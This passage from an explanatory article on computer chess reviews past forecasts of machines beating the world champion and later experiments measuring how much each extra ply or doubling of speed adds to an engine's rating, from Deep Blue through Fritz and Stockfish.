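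Forecasts made with more recent information were not reliably more accurate. Apart from mclure's, the forecasts that erred furthest on the late side were made in 1993, four years before the match. Larsen had just beaten a prototype, and Hyatt had spent years on the problem of isolated passed pawns. Hyatt was right to doubt that Deep Blue would search 14 plies, but he wrongly assumed that a machine that fell short of that depth would need better chess knowledge that was still decades away.

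People who built chess machines and programs tended to predict dates that were too early. Hsu's two predicted dates were also his work schedules, and they didn't allow for a long delay in making the chip. Newborn, who had built a chess program, made a prediction in about 1982 that was ten years too early.

Forecasts of a single win were easier to judge. Wedding and Rubin had both predicted 1996, and Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov on 10 February that year. Eassa had predicted 1993, three years too early. The first match victory followed 15 months later, far sooner than the ten years Eassa had predicted or the 24 years Wedding had.

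Expectations had moved far since Levy's early writing. Levy speculated in about 1973 that no program would become an international master before 2000 and that an electronic champion belonged in science fiction, as quoted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. By 1990 Deep Thought's rating, converted to the international scale, was above the 2400 required for the international master title.

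Anyone who rejects the New York match as proof of superiority has to choose a later date, which changes the error in each projection. Regan's list of later matches includes draws between machines and Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov in 2003, then Deep Fritz's 4–2 win in 2006 over Kramnik, by then the world champion. Measured against 2006, the poll's median was six years early, its mean one year early and Berliner's trend line eight years early. Levy's date of 2014 was eight years late, and the range Thompson gave in 1981 began in 2006.

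That date is probably too late to test what hardware could do, because IBM retired Deep Blue after 1997 and the later matches used commercial programs without Deep Blue's hundreds of special chips. Hsu estimated in 1999 that a new chip design could search about 30 million positions a second, more than ten times as fast as the 1997 chips.

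## Later measurements of the gain from speed and depth

Deep Blue's result in New York implies a gain of about 44 rating points per doubling of speed, a little over half of the 77 its designers had assumed. One match could not show whether the gain had shrunk as machines got stronger or whether games between copies of one program had exaggerated it from the start. By the late 1990s, ordinary computers could search deeper than Belle's nine plies and play thousands of games, so researchers could test both explanations.

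### Self-play with too few games

The table follows the list of self-play experiments in Heinz and adds the final results of his own.

| Program | Year | What differed | Games per match | Average gain | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechMate | 1988 | Thinking time | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling | Slight decline at long times |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | Number of processors | 50 | 109 per doubling | None |
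| Phoenix | 1996 | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | 20 | 228 per ply | Possible drop at the ninth ply |
| The Turk | 1997 | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | 80 | About 200 per ply | Scores rose beyond 6 plies |
| Fritz 6 | 2000–2001 | Depth, 5 to 12 plies | 3,000 | 127 per ply | Clear decline |

Only the Fritz experiment had enough games to show whether the gain was shrinking. The Szabos played 6,882 games with TechMate, but too few of them at the longest thinking times, which mattered most for forecasts. For a gain of 156 points, the standard error is about 10 points with 1,367 games and nearly 70 with 32. Mysliwietz, who tested Zugzwang for a doctoral thesis at Paderborn, could say only that the true gain was probably between 76 and 143 points.

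Junghanns, Schaeffer and three colleagues ran the experiment with The Turk. The deeper copy's score rose steadily beyond six plies, the opposite of diminishing returns, but each measured gain had a standard error of about 45 points. The researchers still believed that returns were diminishing and that two features of the games hid this. The programs made so many errors that deeper search still found plenty to correct, and self-play games were unusually long. A long game gives the shallower copy more chances to make mistakes, so the deeper copy can keep winning even if its advantage on each move is getting smaller.

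Hyatt posted the full Hitech and Lotech results in the newsgroup thread that Arsenault started. They show no decline between neighbouring depths either. Out of 16 points, the deeper copy of Lotech scored 13, 13, 14, 14 and 14, and the deeper copy of Hitech scored 13½, 12, 12, 13 and 13.

In the equal-depth matches, Hitech scored 12 points out of 16 against Lotech at four, five and six plies, 13 at seven, and 13½ at eight and nine. Its lead therefore grew from about 190 rating points to about 290, which is surprising because the average gains per ply had suggested that Lotech was catching up. Berliner's idea of tactical sufficiency predicts a growing lead, but 16 games at each depth are too few to trust the trend.

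### How often a deeper search changes the move

Hyatt and Newborn avoided playing thousands of games by returning to the method Newborn had used with Belle in 1985. For "Crafty Goes Deep" (1997), they had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and counted how often each new ply changed its choice of move. From nine plies to 14, the rate stayed around 15 to 17 percent.

Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, and got similar results. He first removed duplicate positions, leaving 343 (*Experimental Results*). DarkThought also recorded whether each new choice was "fresh", meaning that it had not been the best move at any earlier depth. Programs often choose one of two nearly equal moves at odd depths and the other at even depths, and such a switch adds little. Between 30 and 50 percent of the new choices were fresh.

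At the 14th ply, DarkThought's rate of change fell to 13.7 percent, or about 47 positions instead of the 55 expected at 16 percent. Chance easily explains this difference. When Heinz later extended the searches to 16 plies, the rate was still about 15 percent.

These results seemed to favour constant-gain projections, but the changes of move may have been worth less at greater depth. A new choice at five plies may save a knight, while one at 14 plies may only put the knight on a slightly better square. The gain in rating points can therefore fall even if the program changes its move just as often.

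### 21,000 games with Fritz

For his self-play experiment, Heinz used the commercially available program Fritz 6. Each copy played a copy that searched one ply less deeply, and they played every randomly chosen opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. In a separate match between identical eight-ply copies, White scored 52 percent, so the opening book was reasonably balanced.

Heinz reported early results in 2000 and then extended every match to 3,000 games. The table uses the final scores, which Haworth reproduces in *Self-Play* (2003). The 95 percent margins are calculated from the wins, draws and losses.

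| Match | Deeper copy's wins | Draws | Deeper copy's losses | Gain for the extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 plies v 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 ± 11 |
| 7 plies v 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 ± 10 |
| 8 plies v 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 ± 10 |
| 9 plies v 8 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 134 ± 10 |
| 10 plies v 9 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 115 ± 9 |
| 11 plies v 10 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 92 ± 9 |
| 12 plies v 11 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 84 ± 8 |

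The gain from an extra ply halved between the seventh ply and the twelfth. From the early results, Heinz concluded with 95 percent confidence only that the gains at nine to twelve plies were smaller than those at six to eight. His method overstated the uncertainty when many games were drawn. Haworth treated draws separately and compared every second match, in case odd and even depths behaved differently. He found with more than 99.9 percent confidence that the gain declined.

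Most of the decline came from more draws. The deeper copy lost about as often at 12 plies as at eight, but it won fewer games because its opponent had become good enough to hold a draw.

The Fritz results also fit Deep Blue's. If each extra ply had multiplied the work by 5.5, as in Belle's day, the 84 points gained from the twelfth ply would equal 34 points per doubling of speed. Fritz skipped more of the search than Belle did, so its multiplier was lower. If it was three, the gain would be 53 points per doubling. The New York match implied a gain of 44 points, between these two figures. Haworth left open how much the results depended on Fritz itself, but they show that a gain measured at six or seven plies could be twice the gain at 12.

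### Gains against other opponents

In *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, Nerici (2003) argued that gains should be larger in self-play than against other programs, because the copy that searches deeper finds everything its opponent does. He expected even smaller gains against people, since engines resemble one another more than they resemble humans.

The Swedish rating list can be used to check the gain from speed because its testers play programs on fast computers against a range of programs on slower ones. The title of Nerici's thread gives 35 points per doubling, about a third of the 100 that Thompson remembered. In 2008, the testers replaced a 1.2 GHz machine with a 2.4 GHz quad-core computer, and the average program on the list gained 120 points, according to AI Impacts. That is 40 points per doubling if the new computer is counted as eight times as fast. The true speed-up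 is uncertain, because the new chip did more work per cycle but programs could not make full use of four cores.

Self-play accounts for only part of the gap between 100 points and 35. The programs on the list were much stronger than Belle, so diminishing returns would have reduced their gains even without a change of opponents. Fritz gained only about 34 to 53 points per doubling when playing itself at 12 plies, so self-play can explain little of the gap. Differences in openings also affect the comparison, because a program does not need to search for moves it has prepared. In the forum thread *Elo versus speed*, the programmer Uri Blass noted that extra speed is worth less when each program uses its own large opening book, as on the Swedish list.

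No comparable series of games measures the rating gain against human players. Deep Blue's gain of 44 points per doubling of speed came partly from better software, so speed alone could have added 35 points or fewer.

### Why a modern ply is different

Unlike Belle, modern programs do not search every line to the same depth, and Regan describes two of their shortcuts. With late-move reductions, a program searches only the most promising moves to full depth and the rest several plies less. With null-move pruning, it lets the side that is doing badly move twice in a row. If that side still stands badly, the program assumes it can stop examining the line closely.

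Both shortcuts can miss a good move, but they save so much work that engines now search to very large nominal depths. Regan describes a difficult test position in which Stockfish 8, a free open-source engine, needed 26 plies to settle on the right move. It reached that depth within 20 seconds on an eight-year-old personal computer. If each extra ply multiplied the work by 5.5, extending Deep Blue's ordinary 12-ply search to 26 plies would have taken about 23 billion times as much work.

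In jack512's forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, Hyatt estimated that each extra ply added about 50 points to a modern program's rating and often required less than a doubling of speed. Belle needed about two and a half doublings per ply, so comparing Hyatt's 50 points with Belle's 246 exaggerates the decline. Hyatt's estimate per doubling was 50 to 70 points. In the 2014 blog post *The New Chess World Champion*, Regan wrote that estimates had fallen from 50 points per doubling to nearer 30 in ten years.

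### Present-day engines

Two pages by chess engine testers, *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9* and *time odds matches*, give results for engines playing copies of themselves that had twice the thinking time. The table converts the scores from the second page into rating points.

| Engine | Thinking time doubled | Gain in points | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | At the fastest time limit | 109 | 55% |
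| Stockfish 14 | 2 to 4 seconds | 36 | 83% |
| Stockfish 14 | 4 to 8 seconds | 15 | 88% |
| Stockfish 14 | 8 to 16 seconds | 24 | 89% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 2 to 4 seconds | 43 | 80% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 4 to 8 seconds | 36 | 81% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 8 to 16 seconds | 24 | 92% |

Ratings from March 2026 show an even smaller gain. Stockfish 18 was rated 10 points higher on four processor cores (3836) than on two (3826). However, doubling the cores helps less than doubling the speed. Regan estimated in 2014 that it gave programs only 60 to 65 percent of the benefit.

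The Stockfish project's own tests give a very different answer of 131 points per doubling of thinking time. According to its wiki page *Useful data*, at a very short time limit the engine running on eight processor threads was 327 points stronger than a copy on one thread, but 66 points weaker than a single-threaded copy with eight times as long to think. Adding the two differences gives 393 points for an eightfold increase in time, which is three doublings.

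Short time limits account for part of the difference, and openings may account for more. Only a quarter of the games between eight threads and one were drawn, compared with at least 80 percent in the Stockfish 14 and Dragon matches, which started from balanced openings. For another test on the *Useful data* page, the project used openings in which one side was already about a pawn ahead. Such openings produce more wins and losses, and so larger rating differences between the same two engines. The gain per doubling for a present-day engine can therefore range from about 10 to 130 points, depending on how the testers set up the games.

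Draws also limit how high a rating can go. Regan calculated that if a human rated 2800 could draw just one game in 50 against an engine and lost the rest, the engine's rating could not exceed 3600. More speed would not raise the rating further unless it prevented that draw.

### Modern engines on old hardware

Hippke's 2021 post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates how well the engine Stockfish 8 would have played on the computers of earlier decades. Hippke ran matches between two copies of the engine, one with half as long to think as the other, halved the time repeatedly, and added up the rating losses. The engine played at about 3400 on modern hardware. By this estimate, it would have played at about 3000 on a 1997 personal computer and at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486 chip available in 1994.

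A slightly later chip, the 75 MHz Pentium, ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second. Deep Blue examined more than 30,000 times as many, a difference of about 15 doublings. If Hippke's estimate is right, better software could have made up for nearly all of that difference in speed.

The estimate is rough. The engine lost only 14 points after the first halving, but that match had 100 games, compared with 1,000 in later matches, and even with 80 percent of them drawn the standard error would be about 15 points. Self-play probably exaggerates how much the engine loses on slow hardware. If so, it would have been even stronger on the old machines than estimated. Frequent draws at the top of the scale have the opposite effect, because they make the first losses look too small.

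Hippke was interested in forecasting AI more generally, especially in "hardware overhang", which occurs when computers are fast enough for a task before anyone has written good enough software. He concluded that chess had an overhang of about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The figures support a large overhang in hindsight, but programmers in 1994 did not have Stockfish 8 and could not have known how much computing power a better program would save.

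A similar experiment with another engine, Houdini 3, which Hippke added to the comparison, shows how assuming a constant gain per doubling leads to an overestimate. The first doubling of the number of positions searched per move raised the engine's rating by 208 points, from about 2100 to 2308. The next four doublings added 179, 156, 136 and 134 points, bringing it to 2913. A constant gain of 208 points would have brought it to 3140, which is 227 points too high. That error is close to the 270 points by which Deep Thought's designers overestimated the gain from Deep Blue's actual speed.

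The opposite experiment would be to run a 1990s program on a modern computer to show how much speed alone could have improved it. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke searched a large rating list for such a case but found none. Regan reports a related test from 2014, in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware 50 times as fast. At 50 points per doubling, that speed advantage was worth about 280 points, so a decade of better software must have been worth more.

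### Ratings from the quality of the moves

Regan also estimated ratings without using game results. He had a strong engine, Rybka 3, evaluate the legal moves in each position and compared its evaluations with the moves played. A statistical model trained on games by people rated from 1600 to 2700 converted the size and frequency of the errors into a rating. He left out the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was far ahead.

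By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2850 ± 190 in the 1997 match. Its performance rating was 2853, but with such a wide margin the close agreement is partly luck. Kasparov's moves rated only 2585 ± 260, which fits the view that he played below his usual strength. Deep Blue's 1996 moves rated 2915, slightly higher than in the match it won, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Regan used the same method to rate Deep Thought's moves in seven events in 1988 and 1989. The average, weighted by the precision of each estimate, is about 2755, with a margin of error of 110. Deep Blue's 1997 rating is 95 points higher, with a margin of error of about 220 on the difference, so the true gain could have been anywhere from nothing to about 315 points. At 200 points for each sixfold increase in speed, the gain should have been about 625.

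This comparison probably understates the improvement. Several of Deep Thought's opponents were weak and may have given it easier problems, and Regan cautions that his ratings measure a player's accuracy more than the difficulty the player creates for the opponent. The ratings also depend on agreement with Rybka 3 and become less reliable as they approach 3100. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a gain of 625 points.

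These figures are consistent with Regan's conclusion that Deep Blue fell between the two 1990 projections. Even in 2017, no engine on the competition list he cites was rated above 3230, while Hsu and colleagues had projected 3400. But ratings on that list are not directly comparable with human ratings.

Moravec's 1998 chart shows machine ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences machines could examine grew ten-millionfold. That averages about 82 points per doubling, close to what the old rule of 200 points per ply implies, but the average also includes gains from four decades of better software.

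As Regan reads the chart, Deep Blue searched two plies deeper than Deep Thought 2, which was rated near 2700. If each ply added 200 points, Deep Blue should have reached 3100, at least 350 points above its rating on the chart. Its match performance of 2853 was still about 250 points short of that. The chart is weak evidence on its own because AI Impacts could not find the sources for its ratings.

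### When machines passed the best humans

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the Swedish list because the 1997 match did not settle whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. It concludes that computers overtook the best human players in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the highest rating any human had reached was Kasparov's 2851.

That date depends on how well the Swedish rating scale matched the human one. An error of 100 points would move the date by about two years.

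Games against grandmasters suggest a slightly earlier date. In Regan's list, Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 at Dortmund in 2000. Machines scored 8½ out of 12 against a human team at Bilbao in 2004 and 8 out of 12 in 2005. That same year, the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, a leading grandmaster, 5½–½.

The top computer rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year, the same pace as before Deep Blue. If computers doubled in speed every two years and each doubling added 35 points, faster hardware would account for 17.5 of those points a year and better programs for the rest.
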